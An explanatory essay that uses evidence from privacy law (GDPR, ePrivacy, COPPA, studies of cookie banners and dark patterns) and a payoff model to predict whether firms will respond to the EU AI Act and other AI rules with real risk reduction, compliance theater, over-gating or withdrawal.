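# Predicting how firms will respond to AI regulation from the record of privacy law

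## Privacy law, AI law and the question of what firms will do

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on how organisations may use personal data, began to apply on 25 May 2018. Some American newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, blocked readers in Europe, while others kept those readers and showed them a consent banner. All of these papers were similar businesses subject to the same rule.

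Legislators now face the same uncertainty about AI. They may know what a rule requires but not how firms will respond to it. Privacy law has left a long record of firms' responses, which fall into four kinds. Real risk reduction is a change in a firm's conduct that lowers the harm the rule targets, as when a website stops passing its readers' browsing histories to advertisers. Compliance theater is the use of visible measures that meet the form of the rule but leave the harm about the same. Over-gating is denying a service to more people or uses than the rule requires, to avoid liability. Withdrawal is removing a product or feature from a jurisdiction, delaying it there, or never launching it there.

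The newspapers that blocked European readers count as having withdrawn. Those that showed a consent banner actually reduced risk if refusing consent stopped the tracking, but were engaged in compliance theater if the tracking continued. Readers could not tell from the page whether it had stopped.

### Three privacy laws

The GDPR applies to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so a newspaper in Los Angeles had to decide how to respond. An organisation needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. For most advertising that tracks people from site to site, the relevant basis is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give.

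Each member state has a data protection authority that enforces the GDPR. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. Ireland's authority leads for Google, Meta and several other American technology companies. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Cookie banners come mostly from a law older than the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. The directive, which the EU tightened in 2009, requires a website to get consent before it stores information on a visitor's device or reads information from it. A cookie is a small file stored in this way, often so that an advertiser can recognise the same browser later. Cookies that are strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for, such as remembering the contents of a shopping basket, need no consent. Since 2018,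 consent under the directive has had to meet the GDPR's standard, so a banner that hides the refusal button can breach both laws.

The relevant American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced since 2000. It requires operators to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. This duty applies to services directed to children, and to general-audience services only when the operator has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. An operator that never learns its users' ages may therefore never owe the duty. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, and one service can commit many violations. In 2025 the FTC tightened its COPPA rule, among other things by requiring separate parental consent for many disclosures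 of children's data to third parties, and gave firms until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

### The AI duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and imposes no duties on most of them. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would fall into this group, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that are banned outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The effects of the duties between these two extremes are the hardest to predict.

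The EU AI Act's heaviest obligations concern high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams. Annex I covers AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it.

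A provider of CV-sorting software has to set up a risk-management system, manage the quality of its data, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions for the employers who use the product. *Article 16*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a quality-management system, record-keeping, a conformity assessment before the product goes on sale, a signed EU declaration of conformity, a CE mark (the label certifying that a product meets EU rules) and an entry in a public database. The provider must be able to demonstrate all this if an authority has reason to ask.

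Providers of hiring and credit systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, and not all of them do. A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, even though it falls within a listed use. It must document that conclusion before launch and register the system. The firm that would bear the heaviest duties therefore makes the first judgement on whether they apply.

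Article 50, on transparency, imposes lighter duties and covers far more products. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or deepfakes, and must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control. The Commission published its detailed guidance, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July, only thirteen days before the duties took effect.

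A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, those usable for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The legal publisher Chambers gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the high-risk and transparency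 duties, while the fine for a banned practice can reach 7% of turnover.

Like the GDPR, the EU AI Act applies to some firms outside the EU. Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are established, according to the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published in July 2026.

American rules on AI are narrower and come mostly from states and cities. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, which is small compared with fines based on worldwide turnover.

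New York and California have each passed a law on companion chatbots, products that simulate a friend or partner. Both laws require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both also require operators to disclose that the companion is not human, though in different circumstances. California adds protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors, a test that closely resembles COPPA's actual knowledge standard. California also requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets similar duties.

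### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and delayed them by sixteen months. It delayed the duties for regulated products by twelve months. The dates below come from the regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

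| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency duties; enforcement of these, the bans and the general-purpose model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
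| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

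The last row is an exception to a generous grace period. A high-risk system on the market before its start date must meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit in time can keep selling others of the same design without further certification. This gives makers of hiring software a reason to launch in the autumn of 2027 and then leave the design alone. It is unclear how much the exemption helps makers that retrain their software every few months, since any significant change ends it.

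In the regulation's preamble, Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late and that keeping the old date risked raising costs sharply. The standards matter because a provider that follows a published harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, each firm has to work out for itself what adequate human oversight or data quality means. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

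The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus's changes were largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. This is close to right for listed uses such as hiring, where providers face nearly the same obligations at a later date. Elsewhere the Omnibus did change the substance. It moved machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law. It softened the literacy duty, so that firms must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. It also widened the AI Office's jurisdiction to cover most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. As a result, the main supervisor for many of the best-known chatbots is an EU body in Brussels, whereas under the GDPR it is a national authority.

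The new ban on sexual images is a single AI rule that could produce all four responses. It covers tools made to generate such images, and general image tools from which they are a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider could train its model to refuse and watch for misuse, which would be real risk reduction. It could add a filter that users easily get around, which would be compliance theater and, judging by the wording of the preamble, probably a breach. It could refuse to edit any photograph of a person, or it could switch off the image tool in Europe.

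### Why the evidence has to come from privacy law

By 5 December 2026, that ban had applied for three days. Enforcement of the Article 50 duties and the general-purpose model rules had begun four months earlier, and California's laws on chatbots and frontier developers had been in effect for eleven months. New York City's hiring law has the longest record of any AI duty described here, about three and a half years, but it is a local rule with small fines. There is no record of compliance with the high-risk duties, the main focus of the EU's Act, because nobody has had to comply with them yet.

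Firms' past conduct under privacy law is a better guide than their own forecasts. A company may threaten to leave because it is lobbying against a rule, or promise to comply because it wants a regulator's goodwill. The FTC has enforced COPPA for more than a quarter of a century and European authorities have enforced the GDPR for eight years, in part against companies that now build AI, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. The GDPR also resembles the AI Act in the features most likely to sway a firm's choice, with fines that scale with turnover and a reach that extends to foreign companies. Researchers could also measure what websites did before and after a rule changed, because anyone with a browser can observe a site's behaviour.

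That visibility is also a reason for caution. Outsiders can see a cookie banner and most of the tracking behind it, but a vendor's risk-management file is not public, and they may never learn whether it changed the product. Findings about banners should therefore apply more readily to Article 50's labels, which also inform users, than to the duties on how a vendor builds and tests hiring software.

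The EU also kept to its deadline for the GDPR but postponed the main one for the AI Act. It adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and the law took effect two years later as planned. The AI Act's deadline moved in the week before it fell due. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) gives the vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. A firm that expects a second postponement has less reason to spend money on compliance in 2027 than a website owner had in 2017.

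## How a firm chooses between complying, restricting and leaving

Economists fit a firm's doubts about enforcement into a comparison of payoffs. The firm works out what each possible response would earn, after costs and after the risk of a fine, and picks the best:

Payoff = M − G − C − pF

M is the profit the firm would make in the market without the rule. G is the profit it gives up by turning customers away. C is the cost of the measure itself, such as engineers' time or an age-checking service. F is the penalty, and p is the probability that the firm has to pay it, so the expected penalty is pF. Leaving the market has a payoff of zero, because the firm gives up all of M and pays neither C nor F.

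In an invented example, an online service earns 100 a year in some country, 10 of it from teenagers. The country passes a law requiring safeguards for teenagers, with a fine of 200. Real safeguards would cost 30 and leave a 2% chance of the fine, since even a careful firm can make mistakes. Superficial compliance, such as a warning notice and a policy document, would cost 5 and leave a 10% chance. The firm could also bar teenagers, which the law does not require. Checking ages would cost 4 and leave a 1% chance of the fine, but the firm would lose the 10 from teenagers and another 8 from adults who refuse to prove their age or are wrongly turned away.

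| Response | Profit given up (G) | Cost (C) | Chance of fine (p) | Expected penalty (pF) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk reduction | 0 | 30 | 2% | 4 | 66 |
| Compliance theater | 0 | 5 | 10% | 20 | 75 |
| Over-gating | 18 | 4 | 1% | 2 | 76 |
| Withdrawal | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Over-gating wins by a single point, and the teenagers lose the service. Small changes in the firm's circumstances produce a different winner:

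| Response | Original payoff | Teenagers supply 40% of profit | Same, and theater has a 25% chance of a fine | Original shares, but market profit is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk reduction | 66 | 66 | 66 | −29 |
| Compliance theater | 75 | 75 | 45 | −20 |
| Over-gating | 76 | 46 | 46 | −1.9 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If teenagers supply 40% of the profit, barring them costs too much, so the firm chooses theater. If the regulator then gets better at spotting theater, the firm chooses real safeguards. In the last column the market is tiny but the costs and the fine have not shrunk with it, so every way of staying loses money and the firm leaves. A foreign firm with a few European customers is in roughly this position, because the ceiling on EU fines depends on worldwide turnover and a small audience needs much the same engineering as a large one.

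A bigger fine does not necessarily help teenagers. With the original figures, doubling the fine to 400 cuts the payoff from real safeguards to 62 and from theater to 55, but the payoff from over-gating falls only to 74, so the firm has a stronger reason to exclude teenagers. Catching more theater has a similar effect as long as teenagers supply only 10% of the profit, because it rules out theater and leaves over-gating ten points ahead of safeguards. Cheaper safeguards would change the firm's choice, because they beat exclusion once they cost less than 20. The delay in technical standards for the EU AI Act has the opposite effect, because it makes real safeguards more expensive.

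Market size also affects the choice, because a larger market increases the profit lost to exclusion but not the cost of theater. With teenagers at 10%, over-gating is the firm's best choice when market profits are between about 7 and 106. The firm leaves when profits are below that range and chooses theater when they are above it.

### Where the comparison comes from

The idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the severity of the punishment and other influences on the choice, such as the income a person could earn lawfully. Becker counted tax evasion and white-collar offences as crimes, so the theory was easy to apply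 to companies that break regulations.

People with judicial experience commonly held that raising the chance of conviction deters more than making the sentence harsher. Becker showed that, within the theory, this is true only of offenders who like risk. To someone indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of paying 200 is the same as a 1% chance of paying 2,000, and a government that wants to spend less on investigators will prefer the second. A cautious firm would fear the second more. For such a firm, theater is worse than the first table suggests, because it carries ten times the chance of a large fine that over-gating does. Becker also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe, in which case raising F lowers p.

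*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data protection law. In its illustration, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while defecting exposes it to a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a loss of reputation worth another billion. With a 15% chance that a breach happens and the regulator punishes it, defection costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies. It would keep complying until that chance fell below about 2.9%. The text concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. That conclusion is sound if the company can only comply or defect. If it can also over-gate or withdraw, better detection may only move it from defection to another way of failing its users.

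Estimates for the EU AI Act give a similar threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing a system into compliance can cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. A large vendor of high-risk systems faces a maximum fine of at least €15 million. If it expected a €15 million fine, and ignoring the rules cost nothing else, spending €400,000 to comply would make sense whenever the chance of being fined was above 2.7%. If it expected a tenth of that fine, the threshold would rise to 27%. The maximum fine is therefore a poor guide to what firms will do until regulators have imposed some fines.

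### Evasion, error and avoision

Evasion is breaking a rule and hoping that nobody notices. In the example above, a firm that ignored the law would spend nothing on measures. Theater costs 5, so it beats evasion only if it lowers p, the chance of the fine, by more than 2.5 percentage points. Theater and evasion can overlap, as when a website's refusal button does nothing.

An honest mistake can look the same from outside as deliberate compliance theater. A web developer may install a working consent banner but forget an old advertising script that keeps collecting data. This still counts as compliance theater under the definition used here, which depends on whether harm decreases, not on motive. The definition suits researchers, who seldom know an owner's intentions, but it is less useful to a regulator. A warning letter may be enough to correct a mistake, but it will probably not deter a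 firm that has calculated that it gains by not complying.

Avoision is conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The word combines "avoidance", which is lawful, and "evasion", which is not. Yew and colleagues count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the EU AI Act, runs against the Act's intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. They sort types of avoision by the part of the law that the firm exploits.

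Some firms try to stay outside a law's scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to give plants similar traits without falling under the rules. An AI firm might place a person between its system and the customer and argue that the person makes the decision. If that person worked outside the EU, the firm could also argue that nobody uses the AI's output in Europe. People tend to accept what such systems recommend, so the risk to the customer would hardly change. The drafters of the EU's AI Act foresaw part of this, and its preamble extends the law to foreign providers whose systems' output is intended for use in the EU.

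Other firms claim an exemption. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exception in the international whaling rules. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and relaxes some duties for open-source models. A company could label commercial work as research, or publish a model under an open licence while withholding the documentation others need to use it.

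A firm that cannot escape the law may still be able to move into a category with lighter duties. Chrysler chose dimensions for its 2001 mini-cruiser that qualified it as a light truck, a class with looser environmental requirements than passenger cars. The AI Act treats systems for education as high-risk, so a developer has a reason to sell a general-purpose model that is also good at marking essays. The developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which may keep the small model under the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk with little loss of ability. Or it can describe its product's intended purpose narrowly, in which case a customer who uses the product for something else may take on the provider's legal duties.

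Most of Yew and colleagues' cases come from other fields because little avoision of the AI Act had been documented when they wrote. Courts may reject some of the manoeuvres. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers, but the judge refused to dismiss the case. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds another tactic, passing risk on to users or intermediaries further down the chain, and treats all such conduct as a rational adaptation to rules that become more burdensome as assessed risk rises.

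Clearer rules may encourage compliance theater. He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error and copied their most profitable rivals. Each could choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. When the rules were vague, about 37% of firms ended up just inside the legal limit. When the rules were precise enough for a computer to check, 41% did, and the simulation's measure of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. In a further test, raising the audit rate by a third left harm at 0.196. Harm fell to 0.177 when the audit rate stayed the same but the audit margin varied at random and a check on actual harm was added. The check on harm accounted for most of that reduction. He chose the simulated firms' costs, so the percentages do not describe any industry. The mechanism is still relevant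 to compliance theater, because a regulator that inspects documents gives firms a reason to produce good documents.

### Firms that do not calculate

The main objections to Becker's theory are that some violations involve no choice and that some choices have little to do with penalties. It matters less that managers sometimes guess badly, because Becker did not claim that offenders are perfectly informed or calculate instantly.

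Incompetence is the explanation for noncompliance with the best evidence behind it. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997) reviews two decades of empirical tests of deterrence theory, with much of the data coming from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Plants became safer after inspections that led to a penalty, but the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz argues that busy managers overlook hazards, and that an inspection draws their attention to dangers they would have wanted to fix anyway because accidents are expensive. Regional offices that tolerated minor lapses by cooperative firms and punished deliberate offenders severely also reduced injuries more efficiently than offices that applied penalties strictly by the rules.

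This is strong evidence against a theory in which only penalties matter, but it does not show that firms would ignore a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, because the workplace penalties were tiny. In the payoff formula too, raising a trivial F a little would not change the ranking of the responses. The finding probably applies best to rules with small fines, such as New York City's hiring law, where a firm that fails to publish its audit may not have known that it had to. Scholz still thought the simple model was powerful where laws are clear and firms respond mainly to legal penalties.

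Firms also act on principle, whether they support a law or oppose it. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 people at 20 young American AI companies. Most of the founders approved of privacy regulation, and several had adopted protective practices before any strict law applied to them. Some saw privacy as a selling point, in which case compliance raises M, which the formula doesn't allow for. One company was staying out of markets with strict privacy laws, such as the EU, though its founder expected this to work only for a while. Founders were much less positive about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States. Some worked in regulatory grey areas to avoid its process. One company gave up AI products that its founder believed could save lives, partly because approval was expensive and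 difficult, and moved to a more profitable line of business.

Winecoff and Watkins interpret these interviews using the management scholar Christine Oliver's 1991 typology of five ways organisations respond to outside pressure. Gutiérrez Rincón, in *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*, defines them as follows. Acquiescence is doing what outsiders require. Compromise is partial conformity, often after bargaining. Avoidance is trying to escape the need to conform, defiance is open refusal, and manipulation is trying to change the demand.

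Real risk reduction is a form of acquiescence. Avoidance covers both theater, where the firm disguises its failure to conform, and withdrawal, where it moves out of the rule's reach. Over-gating has no obvious place in the typology, because the firm obeys the rule and then goes further than it requires, at the expense of the people it protects. The payoff formula takes the rule as given, so it leaves out manipulation, such as lobbying for a smaller fine or a later deadline. The sixteen-month delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties was worth money to every firm that had not yet started to comply.

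Oliver predicted that organisations would resist legal coercion more than practices that had spread voluntarily through their field. The founders viewed privacy favourably and disliked the FDA, which fits that prediction. It fits the payoff model equally well, because medical approval costs a startup far more than handling data carefully. The interviews cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

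There is less evidence for imitation. Oliver's theory implies that a firm may adopt a measure largely because its competitors have, and new companies do copy established ones in the hope of looking legitimate. But Winecoff and Watkins found startups copying technology, by building their products on models that large companies and universities had already trained. Firms also imitate each other in He's simulation, but that is an assumption of the simulation and not a result. Imitation would matter a great deal for prediction if it were common, because the first few large firms to respond to a rule could determine what hundreds of others do, regardless of the others' own payoffs.

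Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes a single decision-maker for each market. Gutiérrez Rincón reports that the organisational scholars Pache and Santos criticised models like Oliver's in 2010 for treating an organisation as one player and ignoring the groups inside it. A legal department that takes the blame for fines may want to exclude teenagers, while a product team judged on growth wants to keep them.

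A company may also make one decision for several markets or products. Suppose one company owns ten websites, each of which earns 5 in the country from the earlier example and would leave if it were on its own. If one age check and one policy can serve all ten, and the company risks one fine instead of ten, over-gating has a payoff of 35 and all ten stay. Shared ownership can also lead to more withdrawals. An owner may block a country on all its sites, including one that could have paid for its own compliance, because reviewing each site separately is too much trouble. The Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, which both blocked European readers in May 2018, had the same owner at the time, so counting them as two firms that chose to withdraw probably counts one decision twice.

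## Formal compliance without protection: cookie banners and consent design

Websites with different owners can share a decision because many of them get their cookie banners from the same few consent management platforms, which sell ready-made banners and the software behind them. In August 2019, about a fifth of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom used such a platform, and five platforms supplied 58% of the sites that did, according to industry figures in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020).

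Visitors cannot see whether refusing cookies stops the tracking, so researchers have had to test what happens after the click. They have also tested how banner design affects what people click.

### What happens behind a banner

When someone opens a page, the consent platform's code reads the visitor's IP address to estimate their location and checks the browser for an answer saved on an earlier visit. If it finds none, or the answer has expired, the banner appears. The code records what the visitor clicks and passes the answer to the advertising scripts on the page and to the auction systems where advertisers bid for space. A refusal has an effect only if those scripts respond to it. According to earlier research reviewed in *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019), some consent software cannot block cookies at all, and other packages do so only after someone substantially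 modifies the website.

The website's owner uses the supplier's set-up tool to decide what the banner's first screen offers and which actions count as consent. There are often two more screens behind the first, one listing the purposes of the tracking and the other the companies that receive the data, with a switch for each purpose and company. IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade body, has standardised eleven purposes for these lists, including creating profiles for personalised advertising and measuring how advertisements perform (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026, *Senseful Consense*).

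Websites leave visitors to read all this themselves. In Nouwens and colleagues' 2019 sample, the median site that listed companies named 315. The descriptions averaged almost 8,000 words, or about 32 minutes of reading, and each site had its own list. Bećirović and colleagues tested the wording of banners on 200 websites and found that it required a college graduate's reading level. They could rewrite it for a twelve-year-old, but they could not add information that the banners left out.

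Cookie notices take more work for people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) found that only 39% of the notices tested were announced as soon as the page loaded. A blind visitor may have to search the page for the others, or may never learn that the site asked for consent. The notices that failed legal tests also tended to be the hardest to use with a screen reader.

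A website owner who sells targeted advertising loses money when visitors refuse, and the same owner designs the question.

### How layout changes the answer

Utz and colleagues tested how banner design affects consent on a German website of product information and reviews. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they showed different banners to 82,890 visitors. Some visitors saw a list of cookie categories, such as analytics and marketing, with the boxes empty. Others saw the same list with every box already ticked. Of the visitors who made a decision, 0.16% accepted every category when the boxes started empty, and 83.55% did when they started ticked.

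Those percentages leave out everyone who ignored the banner. Among all visitors, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, against fewer than 0.1% when they were empty. The result does not seem peculiar to one website. Cookiebot, a consent platform, gave the researchers logs of three million decisions on 2,000 sites, where 98.84% accepted everything with ticked boxes and 5.59% with empty ones. People's real opinion of tracking cannot depend on whether the boxes were ticked in advance, so at least one figure in each pair mostly reflects the design of the form.

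Smaller design changes also affected how visitors responded. On a banner whose only button was "Accept", highlighting the button raised the share of mobile visitors who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8%. A notice in the bottom left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 2.9% for a thin bar across the top. A link to the privacy policy, which 92% of the notices in the study's wider sample included, made no significant difference to how people responded.

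The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A subtler design hides the refusal button. Nouwens and colleagues tested its effect on 40 people, using a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into their ordinary browsing. Each person answered eight designs several times, for a total of 1,280 answers. Removing "reject all" from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes or companies on the first screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points.

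The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and they lived in the United States, where real European banners would not interfere, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to the European public. The reason for the effects probably does carry over, because 93% of the interactions never went beyond the first screen. A lawyer can point to a refusal button on the second screen, but few people will find it. Only 17 of the 1,280 answers picked out particular purposes or companies, although the GDPR asks for specific consent.

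### How many banners break the rules

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues used a program to scan the 10,000 most popular UK websites. It could read the consent banners on 680 of them, all built on the five leading consent-management platforms. They checked whether consent required a deliberate act, refusing took no more clicks than accepting, and all optional boxes started empty. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 16.8% treated visiting the page as consent.

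The 11.8% figure applies only to those 680 sites, not to the web as a whole. Actual compliance among them may be lower, because the program could not judge whether the wording was clear.

The pass rate varied widely by supplier. Among sites using Quantcast's banner, 26.2% passed, while none of the 83 using Crownpeak's did. Every supplier except Crownpeak had at least some customers with an acceptable banner, so the software could usually produce one. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell whether the owners had chosen unlawful settings, the suppliers had encouraged them, or the sites were running old versions. Some set-up tools let a customer count scrolling or browsing as consent even after the customer had asked the software to check for visitors from the EU. The researchers proposed that regulators should require suppliers to provide lawful designs. That would be far less work than pursuing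 websites one at a time, and a change to one template could correct hundreds of banners, including those whose owners had made a mistake.

Checking that a cookie banner has a reject button does not show whether rejecting cookies has any effect. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably went on collecting data after a refusal. The figure is uncertain because software judged what each cookie was for. This is the strongest evidence of compliance theater in the record on cookies, although it does not show how many site owners knew that data collection continued.

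Clarke and Mehrnezhad visited websites from the UK in May 2026 and found that accepting a cookie notice increased tracker activity fivefold on average. This is compatible with Bouhoula and colleagues' result, because a site fails their test if it uses a few advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal, even if it would use many more after an acceptance. Some cookies set without consent may also be lawful in the UK now, because a law whose cookie rules mostly took effect in February 2026 exempts certain analytics from the consent requirement.

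Refusal buttons have become more common since 2019, as courts and regulators have begun to punish sites without them, but site owners have found other ways to steer visitors toward consent. For *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) took screenshots of the landing pages of 2,579 websites in December 2024 and sorted the banners by hand into 17 types. They judged 45% of the relevant sites fully compliant. They then ran a computer vision model that estimates which parts of an image draw the eye. On 38% of the compliant banners, the design drew attention to the button that permits tracking. Checking only for a highlighted button, as earlier studies had, would have found 27%, because a button's size and placement also draw attention.

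Websites based in the EU were about 48% more likely than others to use this kind of design. Grossman and colleagues conclude that the firms under the most regulatory pressure are the most inventive in finding legal ways to nudge visitors. The simulated firms in He's study also clustered at the legal limit when the rules became precise. Because the vision model predicts attention rather than clicks, the 38% measures how many owners tried to steer visitors, not whether they succeeded.

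It is debatable whether those banners were lawful. Clarke and Mehrnezhad treat a refusal button that is visually weaker than the acceptance button as a breach, as did the UK regulator's 2019 guidance. Under that test, the share that Grossman and colleagues counted as compliant would have fallen from 45% to roughly 28%. Differences in the tests studies apply are one reason published violation rates vary so much.

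| Study | Sites behind the figure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, September 2019 | 680 UK sites using five platforms | Deliberate consent, equally easy refusal, no pre-ticked boxes | 11.8% passed |
| Bouhoula and colleagues, published 2024 | Sites with a refusal option, among 97,000 popular in the EU | No data collection after refusal | 65.4% probably failed |
| Grossman and colleagues, December 2024 | Relevant sites among 2,579, in and outside the EU | Lawful type of banner, ignoring visual emphasis | 45% passed |
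| Clarke and Mehrnezhad, May 2026 | 1,058 sites with a notice, visited from the UK | Direct refusal, with equal visual emphasis | 50% failed |

The rows cannot be read as a trend because both the samples and the tests changed, but breaches were common in every year studied.

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, looked beyond the first screen of cookie banners. They built a detector for nine dark patterns that earlier tools had missed and ran it on 14,000 websites from the EU, the United States and the global rankings. One pattern is making consent hard to withdraw, although the GDPR requires withdrawal to be as easy as consent. Sites that did this set 25% more cookies on average, but the obstruction may not be the cause, since sites that earn more from tracking also have more reason to obstruct withdrawal. Another pattern is the fake opt-out, in which tracking cookies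 survive a refusal. Some of the nine are less serious. For example, a banner counts as having a dark pattern if its first screen does not define a cookie in plain language, although the researchers concede that the law does not always explicitly require this.

### Paying to refuse

Singh and colleagues also treat "pay or consent" as a dark pattern. Under this model, a visitor must either accept tracking or pay for access without it. The website of the German magazine Hörzu asked visitors to pay €4 or allow 207 outside companies to profile them. The Spanish news site El Confidencial asked for €36.

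The legal dispute is over whether consent is "freely given". The GDPR requires that people be able to refuse without detriment, and critics regard a fee for refusing as a detriment. Publishers reply that nobody is entitled to free journalism, and that a subscription without tracking is a fair and transparent alternative to sharing data.

European regulators have not settled whether a website may make visitors choose between accepting tracking and paying a fee. Grossman and colleagues report that most national data protection authorities, including France's, allow this if the price is reasonable, and so class such banners as probably compliant. Singh and colleagues read European guidelines as forbidding them. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, issued an opinion that covered only large online platforms. It concluded that in most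 cases these platforms could not obtain valid consent by offering only this choice, and it encouraged them to add a free version with less intrusive advertising. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the choice it had offered on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, so the fine did not settle what a newspaper may do under the GDPR.

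Whether "pay or consent" protects people or is only formal compliance depends on how many of them pay. Subscribers are better protected if the site actually stops tracking them. Everyone else is tracked as before and loses the option to refuse for free, which an ordinary banner should give them.

### A fair banner that nobody reads

A harder case is a website that makes its accept and refuse buttons the same size and colour, starts no tracking before visitors answer, and obeys a refusal. Most visitors still dismiss the banner without reading it. In a 2023 industry study that Bećirović and colleagues cite with caution, 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% refused everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings.

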